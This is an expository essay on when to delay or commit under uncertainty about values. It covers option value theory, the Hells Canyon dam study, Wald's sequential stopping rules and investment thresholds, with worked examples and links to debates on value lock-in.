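# The cost of delay and the cost of fixing values too early

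## Waiting too long and committing too early

People who are unsure what is valuable can keep inquiring or commit to the values they now hold. While they inquire, they go without whatever good a decision would have done. Committing ends the delay, but the values may be mistaken and the commitment impossible to undo. Economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers have often considered such a commitment a worse error than needless inquiry, because the delay is finite, while people who commit irreversibly to mistaken values may lose something for good, along with the means of noticing the mistake and correcting it.

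Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States, is the deepest gorge in North America. Around 1970 developers wanted a federal licence to dam it for electricity. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) examined whether the most profitable of the proposed dams was worth building. The customary accounting favoured the dam, which would yield benefits of $2.9 million a year, while the fishing and hunting it would displace were worth about $900,000 in the first year. But a dam saves less money each year as other power stations improve, while demand for wild country grows and nobody can make more of it. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculated how large the canyon's first-year benefit had to be for its present value (the sum of all future benefits, with later ones discounted) to match the dam's. At a discount rate of 9 percent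 and with middling assumptions about growth, it had to be about $80,000. Across all the combinations of rates they tabulated, the required benefit ranged from roughly $40,000 to $147,000, so the value of fishing and hunting alone was about six times the highest requirement.

Either kind of forecast could have been wrong. If the government had waited and energy costs had stopped falling and begun to rise, it would have waited too long, but it could still have built the dam after losing some years of cheap power. If it had built the dam and then found that people valued the canyon more than anyone had expected, it would have committed too early and been unable to restore the canyon.

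Fisher and colleagues also found that, because the dam's advantage shrinks every year, it should be built immediately or not at all. Waiting makes sense only for someone who may still learn that the forecasts, or the values behind them, were wrong.

### The terms

The power forgone while the canyon stands empty is a *delay cost*, which is whatever people forgo or suffer while they put off a decision. The *reversal cost* of a choice is what it takes to undo it. Flooding the canyon is an *irreversible commitment*, a choice that nobody can undo or whose reversal cost exceeds the loss from leaving the mistake in place.

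An *incomplete value* is a value or objective that leaves out something that matters. The older guidelines for river projects, for example, counted the electricity but left out the ruined landscape as an "extra-economic" matter. Fisher and colleagues included the landscape in their calculation, but they acknowledged that their own objective was incomplete too, since they could price a day's angling but not the canyon's worth to science.

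*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values governs what happens and is very unlikely ever to change. The short definition in EA Forum's *Value lock-in* is stricter and requires that the values can no longer change at all. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, rejects the emphasis on impossibility because the central cases include rulers who could revise their values but never will. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who treat lock-in as an event. Before the event, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values; afterward, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it. The difference between such an event and an ordinary influence on the future is a matter of degree, since "much smaller"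 and "very unlikely" have no sharp thresholds. A constitution that forbids its own amendment is a weak attempt at lock-in because a later generation can reinterpret it or overthrow it.

### Degrees of irreversibility

In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) judge whether a decision is reversible by whether people can repair its consequences, since every act is irreversible in the trivial sense that it can't be undone in the past. A manufacturer who makes too much this month can make less the next, so that decision is reversible for practical purposes. Building too large a factory is harder to reverse because the manufacturer is stuck with it for years, though the effect on the economy as a whole is hardly noticeable. Destroying the geysers of Yellowstone would be harder still to reverse. A legislature that protects them as a park can repeal the law if the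 country ever desperately needs geothermal power. But if a power company draws off the superheated water, the underground pressure eventually drops until the geysers stop, and no technology can bring them back.

Demolishing a dam does not restore the valley. Sediment settles in the still water, and soaked banks can slide into the reservoir when its level falls, as Fisher and Krutilla report happened at a reservoir in upper Hells Canyon. Once the dam is gone, different plants and animals colonise the altered ground. A felled old forest is an intermediate case, since something like it may grow back after centuries. Fisher and Krutilla follow the economist Burton Weisbrod in holding that when restoration would take too much money or time, much the same care is needed as when it is impossible.

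The effects of a mistake can fade by themselves, or somebody can work to undo them. MichaelA (2023) draws this distinction in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post on when to delay. He applies it to political campaigns, where an issue that activists have pushed onto politicians' agendas may drop off again once they stop pushing, and he expects fading to matter more than active repair. Fisher and colleagues had already included fading in their model of the canyon, as a yearly rate at which developed land reverts to the wild. At 2 percent a year, half the development would still be there after 35 years. Such reversion reduces the harm of a mistake, but it may still be far too slow for the people who have to live with it.

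Whether a commitment counts as irreversible also depends on what people value. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, separate technical from economic irreversibility. The owners of a steel mill beside a lake could convert it into a bowling alley, but building the mill is economically irreversible if no one expects that the conversion could ever pay. Conversely, a pollution policy that wipes out the lake's trout may still be economically reversible if the trout matter little compared with the decision-maker's other aims. A person whose incomplete values leave out trout will therefore see nothing irreversible in losing them, so the mistake in their values also keeps them from seeing the reason for caution.

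### The argument in five premises

The case for waiting rests on five premises.

1. We are unsure what is valuable.
2. Inquiry tends to improve our view.
3. Waiting keeps the choice open.
4. The costs of delay are bounded.
5. Nobody can repair a mistaken commitment.

The conclusion that we should wait follows only if all five premises, each a matter of degree, hold well enough. Doubt alone is not a reason to delay. As MichaelA points out, delay can beat acting now only if we expect to decide with better information later, or expect the act itself to do more good later. Fisher and Hanemann add that new information is worthless to a decision-maker who can no longer act on it. For example, an inquiry into whether to flood a valley is no use if it reports after the valley is under water. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, likewise applies its adjusted rule for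 cost-benefit analysis only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present.

A rough inequality shows how the premises combine. Let p be the chance that the proposed commitment is a mistake, q the chance that inquiry would reveal such a mistake in time to avoid it, L the loss if the mistake stands, and C the cost of the delay. Committing now carries an expected loss of pL. Waiting costs C and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − q)L, because some mistakes will escape notice. Waiting is therefore better when

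pqL > C.

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, waiting is worthwhile when the loss is more than ten times the cost of delay. Even a short delay is a waste if we are certain of our values, which makes p zero, or if inquiry teaches nothing, which makes q zero. The case for delay is also weaker when mistakes are easy to repair, since the loss from a mistake that people can undo is never more than the repair plus the harm done before it. If someone else may flood the valley while we deliberate, q falls because we may discover the mistake too late. The inequality overstates the case for waiting in one respect, since it ignores the chance that people will reason their way out of a sound commitment.

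The argument does not need L to be infinite, though writers often describe the asymmetry as a finite cost against an infinite one. Under the middle assumptions of the Hells Canyon study, the dam's lifetime earnings had a present value of $13.8 million, while the fishing and hunting were worth about $154 million. The loss of the canyon would be permanent but its price is finite, and a ratio of eleven to one is enough to decide against the dam. An infinite L would also justify never committing to anything, because any chance of a mistake, however small, would justify any finite delay as long as inquiry might find the mistake, and then another delay after that.

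### Status quo bias, risk aversion and free waiting

Preserving flexibility sometimes requires changing the status quo. In the canyon, the choice that keeps options open happens to be the one that leaves things as they are, so status quo bias, a preference for the existing state merely because it exists, would give the same advice. Fisher and Hanemann studied a case in which the advice differs. A lake receives sewage, and at some point the damage becomes permanent: nutrients go on circulating after the discharge stops, and a less desirable fish may replace the trout for good. Here pollution is the status quo, and the choice that preserves flexibility is to build a treatment plant. If the authorities build it and later learn that the lake was never in danger, or that later generations care little for it, they can let the pollution resume. If they do nothing and learn the opposite, they cannot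 bring the trout back, which is a reason to build the plant.

The asymmetry does not depend on risk aversion either. A risk-averse person accepts a lower average return for less variation in the outcome. Fisher and colleagues looked for the plan with the highest expected benefit, without assuming risk aversion, and remarked that an allowance for uncertainty might weigh further against the dam. Fisher and Hanemann find a premium on flexible choices whether the decision-maker is risk-averse or risk-neutral. This is because waiting for information can raise the average result, so even a gambler who loves risk would prefer to see the card before betting if looking cost nothing.

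Looking longer before acting usually does have drawbacks, however, and people who argue for keeping options open sometimes forget them. Often an action can't be taken later, or not with the same result. MichaelA wrote his post because he kept hearing that it always can. A campaign that starts five years late has five fewer years to do good, and it may miss the one moment when a government was ready to listen. He thinks that delay very often throws away significant value, and that where we expect to learn little, we should probably go ahead with an action that looks good. So waiting preserves the option to act only to some degree, and that option may lose value every year.

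### Ancestry

The oldest strand of the argument concerns opinion. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that human judgement is reliable only because our errors are "corrigible", by discussion as well as experience, and that we may therefore rely on it only while we keep the means of correcting it at hand. He accepted that governments must act on fallible opinions, as they do when they levy taxes and wage wars, but he objected to assuming an opinion true "for the purpose of not permitting its refutation". The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce put a similar thought as a rule in a manuscript of about 1899, quoted in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *In the Way of Inquiry • Obstacles* (2015): "Do not block the way of inquiry." In 1974 two economic papers expressed the value of an open choice mathematically, one by Claude Henry and the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty,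 and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher. Recent writers on the long-term future have applied the same concern to the values of a whole civilisation. In passages from *What We Owe the Future* (2022) collected in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill urges as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in, ideally through a "long reflection", a safe and stable period for moral debate. In another passage, quoted in Crooked Timber's critical review *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he prefers locking in open-minded values to locking in narrow ones, and thinks it better still to remove the risk of lock-in altogether.

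## What it is worth to keep an irreversible choice open

Arrow and Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, reduced the choice between preserving and developing to two periods, a present and a future, with better information arriving in between. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) relates their idea to the value of information in general. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) restates the model in notation that splits the gain from waiting into the *quasi-option value*, which comes from learning, and the *simple option value*, which comes from being able to commit later even if people learn nothing in the meantime.

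### The two-period model

Suppose a town is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. Let x₁ be 1 if the town floods the valley in the first period and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ be 1 if the valley is flooded in the second period and 0 if it isn't. If the town waits, it can choose either value of x₂, but if it floods the valley in the first period, x₂ must be 1. This restriction is the only way irreversibility enters the model.

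The town's total payoff is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ). Here u₁ is the first-period payoff, u₂ is the second-period payoff discounted to the present, and θ (theta) is whatever the town doesn't know at the start. θ may be a fact, such as the future price of power, or it may be how much the valley is worth, provided the town can put every payoff on one scale. The town may learn θ between the two periods.

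Suppose flooding a valley for a reservoir brings a town 2 units of benefit in the first period. In the second period, the flooded valley brings 10 units with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the loss occurring if the valley turns out to have been worth far more than the reservoir. Leaving the valley alone brings nothing in either period. If the town waits until the second period to flood, it misses the first 2 units but faces the same possible gain or loss.

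Traeger compares four positions that differ in what the town can still do and what it will know. E stands for the expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

| Position | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flood now, V(1) | u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] | 2 + 6 − 4 = 4 |
| Never flood, Vⁿ(0) | u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] | 0 |
| Wait without learning, Vᵖ(0) | u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | max(0, 6 − 4) = 2 |
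| Wait and learn, Vˡ(0) | u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The superscripts stand for "now or never", "postponement" and "learning". Flooding now needs no superscript because it is worth 4 whatever the town learns, since x₂ can no longer change. The two kinds of waiting differ only in the order of "E" and "max". Without learning, the town must pick a single action and accept its average result. With learning, it picks the best action in each case, flooding in the good one and holding back in the bad one, and the value of waiting is the average of those results.

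### When to commit

The *net present value*, or NPV, is the customary test in cost-benefit analysis. It compares doing the project now with never doing it:

NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0) = 4 − 0 = 4.

Since this is positive, the customary advice is to flood. Traeger defines the simple option value (SOV) and the quasi-option value (QOV) as

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) = 2 − 0 = 2,

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 6 − 2 = 4.

A town that expects to learn should flood now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns the left side into NPV. The right side becomes Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is the sum of QOV and SOV because Vᵖ(0) cancels. Hence the town should commit now only if

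NPV > QOV + SOV.

In the example, 4 is less than 6, so the town should wait even though the project looks good. If the two numbers were equal, the timing would make no difference.

A town that left out SOV and compared only NPV and QOV, which are both 4 here, would wrongly think the choice a tie. It would overlook that it can still build the reservoir in the second period and expect 2 from it even if no news arrives. As Traeger explains, the cost of turning the project down today is therefore only the cost of delaying it.

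### Why risk aversion is not needed

The town in the example compares only averages. Flooding now leads to a total of 12 or −8, with an average of 4, while waiting and learning leads to 10 or 0, with an average of 6. Waiting is also less risky, but it would be the better choice even if the town didn't care about risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a general proof that QOV cannot be negative. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the average of the best results is at least as high as the best average. Someone who learns θ can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so learning cannot make the average worse. The payoffs may be sums of money, or units of utility if the decision-maker dislikes risk.

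All 4 units of QOV come from the bad case. If the valley turns out to be worth little, the town floods it, as it would have done without the news. If the valley turns out to be precious, which has probability 0.4, the news saves the town a loss of 10. Bernanke (1980) reached the same conclusion in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, while trying to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. He showed that possible good news does not affect whether an investor should commit now or wait. The investor should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

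It follows that a large NPV is no reason to hurry. If the good outcome in the example were 1,000 instead of 10, flooding now would be worth 598, but waiting would be worth 600. Conversely, a project with a small NPV can be worth starting now. Suppose a project pays 2 now, followed by a gain of 2 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 10 with probability 0.1. Its NPV is only 2.8, but the town should go ahead because waiting would be worth 1.8. Bernanke concluded that investors should sometimes defer a project with an arbitrarily large present value while undertaking another with a small one.

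### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Economists who study corporate investment arrived at a related measure by comparing an investment opportunity to a call option, the right to buy an asset at a set price without any obligation to do so. A firm that invests exercises the option and can no longer wait for news. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this approach widely known in a book of 1994. In Traeger's notation, their option value is

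DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

The Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) is the value of a firm's or town's best choice when it can wait and learn, minus the value of its best choice when it must decide now or never. In the example, DPOV is 6 − 4 = 2. The town should wait if DPOV is positive, but if it is zero, the ordinary net present value (NPV) test gives the right answer.

QOV is larger, at 4, because it measures what learning is worth to a town that will wait anyway. DPOV also takes into account that a town forced to decide at once would have flooded the valley and gained 4. An adviser who could promise to reveal θ before the second period could therefore charge the town at most 2. Fisher and Hanemann make the same distinction. They call option value the value of information *conditional* on not having developed the land, and show that it is never less than the unconditional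 value.

Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof and split DPOV into QOV plus a pure postponement value, which is what waiting gains or loses if no news comes. In the example this is Vᵖ(0) − V(1) = −2, so DPOV is 4 − 2 = 2. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, identified the conditions under which Fisher's claim holds. For instance, the two values are equal when a town expecting no news would wait anyway and would gain nothing from a later chance to build.

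The terms are still easy to confuse. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better choice between developing now and preserving forever. Traeger calls this quantity DPOV, and in the flooding example it would be 2 rather than 4.

Economists disagree about whether quasi-option value (QOV) is useful for making decisions. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) illustrates the dispute with a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will be 100 or 300 with equal probability, and it will then stay there forever. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth 600, waiting without learning is worth 545, and waiting with learning is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck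 option value (DPOV), which compares waiting with learning to building now, is therefore 173. QOV, which compares waiting with and without learning, is about 227. If the first year's price rose by 50, DPOV would fall by 50, but QOV would not change. The paper concludes that QOV gives bad advice on its own, and that adding simple option value (SOV) to it only reproduces the Dixit-Pindyck answer.

That is correct for the decision, and Traeger agrees that DPOV is the simpler rule. But he prefers the sum of QOV and SOV for understanding the trade-off. The split is useful in arguments about delay because a critic who doubts that we will learn anything from inquiry disputes only QOV. If the critic is right, the town in the example should flood at once, since 4 is more than the 2 it could still get by building later.

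### Mistakes that can be undone

So far the town has been certain to learn the truth and unable to drain the valley. Both assumptions can be relaxed. Let

- b be the benefit of committing in the first period, which is the delay cost,
- p be the chance that the commitment is a mistake,
- L be the loss if the mistake stands, and G the gain if there is no mistake,
- q be the chance that the truth comes out between the periods, and
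- c be the reversal cost.

Suppose the town is equally likely to learn the truth whether or not it has committed, and that it can wait and still commit later on the same terms. Let M = (1 − p)G − pL be the expected second-period payoff of a commitment if nobody learns anything new, and suppose M ≥ 0.

A town that waits and learns nothing will then go ahead in the second period, because on average it does not lose by doing so. A town that waits and discovers the mistake avoids the loss L. This happens with probability qp, so waiting is worth

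M + qpL.

A town that commits at once receives b. If it later discovers a mistake, it can pay c to undo it or live with the loss L, and it will choose whichever is smaller. Discovery therefore saves it L − min(c, L), and committing now is worth

b + M + qp[L − min(c, L)].

M and qpL appear in both expressions and cancel. Committing now is better when

b > q × p × min(c, L).

When reversal costs at least as much as the mistake itself, the right-hand side is qpL. The rough inequality for waiting, pqL > C, is this special case, with C as the delay cost. In Traeger's terms, NPV is then b + M, SOV is M and QOV is qpL. SOV cancels the M in NPV, so the town only has to compare the first period's benefit, b, with the value of learning, qpL.

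The cancellation also shows that the asymmetry arises because news is worth more to a town that has waited. The news is worth qpL to that town and qp[L − min(c, L)] to one that has already committed. The second value is zero if the commitment is irreversible. The premium on waiting is the difference between the two values.

Dixit and Pindyck's *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (1997) distinguishes two options. The opportunity to invest later is a call option, which makes a firm less willing to invest now. The ability to pull out is a put option, like the right to sell an asset at a set price, and makes the firm more willing to invest. Dixit and Pindyck had analysed both in a two-period model with Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly, in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (1996). In that analysis, waiting has value because the firm can invest later. Irreversibility,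 which is commonly given as the reason, instead removes the put option that would otherwise offset the call option.

If the town in the example could drain and restore the valley for free, waiting and learning would still be worth 6. But the town could also flood the valley first, collect the 2 units, and restore the valley if the news were bad. Flooding would then be worth 8, and the difference of 2 between flooding and waiting is the delay cost. The put option is worth 4, the same as QOV.

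### Varying the terms

In the example, b = 2, p = 0.4, L = 10 and q = 1, and the reversal cost is so high that nobody would pay it. The right-hand side of the rule is then 4, which is more than b, so the town should wait. If only one number changes, the town should commit if the reversal cost is below 5 (because 0.4 × 5 = 2), the chance of learning (q) is below one half, the first period's benefit (b) is above 4, the chance of a mistake (p) is below 0.2, or the loss (L) is below 5. Smaller changes can also justify committing when combined. A reversal cost of 6 or a 75 percent chance of learning is not enough alone, but together they reduce the right-hand side to 0.75 × 0.4 × 6 = 1.8, slightly less than the delay cost of 2.

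Once c is above L, increasing it further has no effect, because nobody would pay to undo the mistake anyway. Commitments that look cheap to reverse need more care, because the relevant cost is the one people would face when they want to reverse. In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a steelmaker will want to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when no one else will pay anything near its replacement cost. Estimating c from the price of steel plants in good years would make the investment look much safer than it is.

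Because q is the chance of settling a doubt in time, uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the investment decision, as Bernanke concluded. He pictured an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, with the share of white marbles as the estimated chance of a favourable outcome. Each outcome adds a marble of the matching colour. If three of five marbles are white, one black marble lowers the estimate from 60 percent to 50. If 300 of 500 are white, one black marble hardly changes it. If two investors have the same estimate, the one with the fuller urn should commit more, since that investor will learn little from another period of observation.

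Drawing one more marble may be worthless even to the investor who has drawn only five. Suppose the town estimates the chance that flooding will turn out well from five marbles, three of them white. One more black marble would make the chances even, and with 10 to gain or lose, the town would expect to break even by flooding. It would still have no reason to change its plan, so it would gain nothing by waiting for that marble. News has value only if it could be bad enough to change what people do. When news arrives little by little, people also have to decide how long to wait, and economists often model that decision in continuous time, with a threshold at which to commit.

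In the flooding example, the delay cost is the 2 units lost in the first period. Delay can also reduce a project's value by pushing every later benefit further into the future. Traeger works through a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Doing it now has an NPV of 1. Let β be the discount factor, the present value of one unit received a period later. Waiting until the outcome is known is worth 3β/2, because the decision-maker goes ahead only in the good case. Waiting is better only if β is greater than two thirds. For a one-year delay that is almost always true, because β falls to two thirds only at an interest rate of 50 percent. At 3 percent a year, β falls to two thirds after a delay of about fourteen years.

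### Where the simple rule fails

The rule b > q × p × min(c, L) assumes that M is not negative. Suppose the loss in the flooding example is 20 instead of 10, the flooding is irreversible and q is one half. Then M is 6 − 8 = −2. Under the simple rule, the town should commit whenever b is above 4. But if the town waits and learns nothing, it should leave the valley alone, which saves it 2 on average. This happens half the time, so the true threshold is higher by 1, at 5. At b = 4.5, for example, committing is worth 2.5 and waiting is worth 3. If the town had no chance of learning, the threshold would be 2, which is the ordinary NPV test.

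The derivation also treats commitment as all or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann prove that the prospect of learning never increases development in the first period, but only for this case, and Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need modifying when partial development is possible. Bernanke extended his own rule to projects of any size. Under his assumptions, an investor should expand the commitment until the cost of waiting to add one more unit equals the expected gain from waiting. If the valley can be divided, a town could apply this rule by flooding only the part it is least likely to regret losing.

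Fisher and Hanemann also assume that learning does not depend on development. This is reasonable when the question is whether a wild species has some medical use, since researchers can study the species without clearing its habitat. The assumption does not hold when people can learn only by acting, and the chance to learn may then be a reason to commit earlier.

### Estimates of its size

Fisher and Hanemann show how to calculate an option value using a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year and resists several major viruses, so breeders might use it to create a cheaper perennial corn. It would have been lost if someone had developed the land first. Fisher and Hanemann assume that preservation has a 25 percent chance of bringing any such benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and that development has a 90 percent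 chance of bringing a benefit, with a maximum of $7 billion.

Under these assumptions, the expected future benefit is $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, but the option value is still $0.328 billion. Development should go ahead at once only if its first-period benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. Someone who ignored the chance to learn would develop if they exceeded them by any amount. Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge that the figures are partly hypothetical, and they had to assume that nobody yet knew about the plant. The example still shows that learning can matter even when the expected payoff strongly favors development, though its value may be modest. A dam or plantation with large immediate benefits would easily exceed the $0.328 billion threshold.

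Estimates are scarce. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's forests justified conserving more of them. The effect was considerably smaller than that of more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world and how fast their value would rise as they became scarcer. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, asking in effect how much compensation they would need to decide on an improvement now rather than a year later, when they would know more. The compensation came to more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement on average. The survey had only 158 respondents and measured stated rather than actual payments, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere.

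Adding quasi-option value (QOV) to a valley's worth as a separate benefit, alongside the fishing and the scenery, risks counting it twice. The OECD rejects this approach, quoting a textbook by Freeman and colleagues that describes QOV as a benefit of better decision-making procedures. A town that has compared flooding the valley now with waiting and then choosing well has already included the value of learning in the comparison.

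## When to stop inquiring and decide

In the two-period model, news arrives once and the town then decides. Most inquiry brings news a little at a time, and after each piece people can either decide or keep inquiring. They therefore need a *stopping rule*, a rule for when to stop inquiring and decide. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the classic one in the 1940s, in his theory of sequential analysis.

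### Wald's thresholds

An inquirer who follows Wald's method tracks the odds between two hypotheses, for example that flooding a valley is right and that it is a mistake. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its chance if the second is true. The inquirer accepts the first hypothesis when the odds rise above an upper threshold, accepts the second when they fall below a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. The inquirer sets the thresholds further apart when errors would be more harmful, and closer together when observations are more burdensome.

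Suppose the town starts at even odds and can consult independent signals, each of which is right 70 percent of the time. A signal in favour of flooding multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a signal against divides them by the same number. Opposite signals cancel, so only the lead matters: 22 signals to 18 is as strong as four to none. At a lead of k, the chance that the leading answer is wrong is

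e = 1 / (1 + (7/3)ᵏ).

The lead moves towards the right answer by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per signal. When the town stops, the lead is k in favour of the right answer with probability 1 − e, and k in favour of the wrong answer with probability e. The town therefore needs an average of k(1 − 2e)/0.4 signals.

| Lead at which the town stops | Chance of error | Average number of signals | Cost of an error, in signals, at which this lead is best |
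|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 17 to 36 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 73 to 152 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 14.8 | 330 to 740 |
| 9 | 0.05% | 22.5 | 3,900 to 9,000 |

Raising the required lead from 4 to 9 makes an error about 67 times less likely but makes inquiry about 2.4 times as long. This is one reason the protection against error can be worth the delay. The last column compares the extra signals with the errors they prevent. If an error is as bad as waiting for 100 signals, the town should stop at a lead of 4. It should insist on 9 only if an error is at least as bad as waiting for 3,900.

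Making the error ten times as harmful justifies waiting for only about seven more signals, so the best delay grows much more slowly than the loss. Even if an error did as much harm as waiting for a billion signals, the best lead would be 23, which takes about 58 signals to reach. A very large loss therefore justifies a moderately long inquiry, provided the loss is finite and the signals are good.

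Deciding as the evidence comes in also saves time. A town that fixed the number of signals in advance and followed the majority would need 19 signals for an error of 3.3 percent, twice the average under Wald's method, because it could not stop early in clear cases. But a town that decides as it goes has to look more than one signal ahead. At a lead of 3, the next signal cannot change which answer is leading, so it is worthless on its own, like the sixth marble in the earlier example. It is still worth going on because a run of contrary signals could change the answer.

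So far the two errors have been equally serious. If the town can never undo flooding the valley but can always reconsider a refusal, it should demand more evidence before flooding than before refusing. Suppose it floods when the signals in favour lead by 9 and drops the project when the signals against lead by 4. It will then approve about 1 in 2,100 mistaken projects and drop 3.4 percent of sound ones. The inquiry takes about 21 signals on average if the project is sound and 10 if it is a mistake.

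Guarding against error takes few signals only because each one is fairly reliable. With signals that are right 55 percent of the time, the town would need a lead of 17, and about 159 signals on average, to reduce the error to roughly 3 percent. If an error does as much harm as waiting for 100 signals, the town does best to stop at a lead of 2, after about four signals, and accept a 40 percent chance of being wrong. If moral arguments are closer to 55 percent reliable than to 70, long reflection is much less worthwhile than the table suggests.

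### Signals that share a bias

The table also assumes that the signals err independently. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the inquiry has a flaw that makes each signal point the wrong way 70 percent of the time. The experts might all have learned the same incomplete value, which counts the valley's fish but not its landscape, or someone with a stake in the reservoir might have taken control of the inquiry. The chance of error is then 7.9 percent at a lead of 4 and just over 5 percent at a lead of 9, and it never falls below 5 percent however long the town waits. A town that doesn't suspect the flaw will underestimate the chance of error at a lead of 9 by a factor of about 100.

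The flaw has little effect on when the town should stop. Going from a lead of 4 to a lead of 9 still lowers the chance of error by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 when the signals are independent. But the flaw makes other kinds of evidence much more valuable. If an error is as bad as having to gather 10,000 signals, the remaining 5 percent chance of error is as bad as having to gather 500. More signals of the same kind cannot reduce that chance, so a source that would reveal the flaw would be worth using even if it were almost as burdensome as gathering 500 signals.

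### How much a project should be worth before a firm commits

In the signal example, the right answer never changes and the town gradually discovers it. A firm considering building a factory, by contrast, may know exactly what the factory is worth today but not what it will be worth next year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, asked how far the value of such a project, V, must rise before a firm should pay an irreversible cost, I, to get it.

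They assumed that V follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random walk in which the percentage changes have a constant average and a constant volatility, σ (sigma). While the firm waits, it misses the income the finished project would pay, a yearly share δ (delta) of V. This missed income is the firm's delay cost, like the rent missed by someone who puts off buying an apartment building.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, derives the threshold step by step. Let r be the interest rate and F(V) the value of the opportunity to invest. Until the firm invests, the opportunity pays no income, so its expected growth has to match what the same money would earn elsewhere. This condition gives the equation

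½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0.

Since an opportunity to buy a worthless project is itself worthless if the project will stay that way, F(0) is zero. The solution is then F = aVᵝ, where a is a constant and

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²).

(This β is unrelated to the discount factor in the earlier example.) At the threshold V*, the firm must gain as much by investing as by keeping the opportunity, so a(V*)ᵝ = V* − I. The two values must also change at the same rate there, so aβ(V*)ᵝ⁻¹ = 1. Otherwise the firm could do better by investing at a slightly different value. The second condition implies that a(V*)ᵝ equals V*/β. Substituting this into the first gives V*/β = V* − I, and therefore

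V* = βI/(β − 1).

In the standard case, the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent. Then β is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel found the same threshold for parameters they considered reasonable. If a project costs 1 and is worth 1.5, investing today would bring a net gain of 0.5, but the opportunity to invest is worth 0.56, so the firm should wait.

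The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. It rises to about 2.8 times the project's cost if volatility is 30 percent, and falls to about 1.4 times if the payout rate is 8 percent. At a payout rate of 1 percent, it exceeds six times the cost. If the payout rate is zero, the firm loses nothing by waiting and, as Pindyck points out, would never invest, no matter how valuable the project became.

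Even the best rule often leads to no commitment. In the standard case, if the firm is indifferent to risk, the project's value, V, has no upward trend, and a project now worth exactly its cost has only an even chance of ever being worth twice as much. Greater volatility makes the opportunity more valuable but also makes the firm slower to use it. Pindyck suggests that this helps explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict, paid more than ever for land that might hold oil but spent less on developing it.

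Someone unsure about values may not even know the probabilities, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) examines an investor who considers a range of possible growth rates and assumes the worst. If the payoff comes as a single sum at the moment of investing, this pessimism makes waiting look less rewarding, which lowers the payoff at which the investor stops waiting and invests. With an interest rate of 20 percent, expected growth of 10 percent and volatility of 20 percent, Delaney's formula gives a threshold of 235 for a project that costs 100. If the worst growth rate the investor considers is zero, the threshold is 137.

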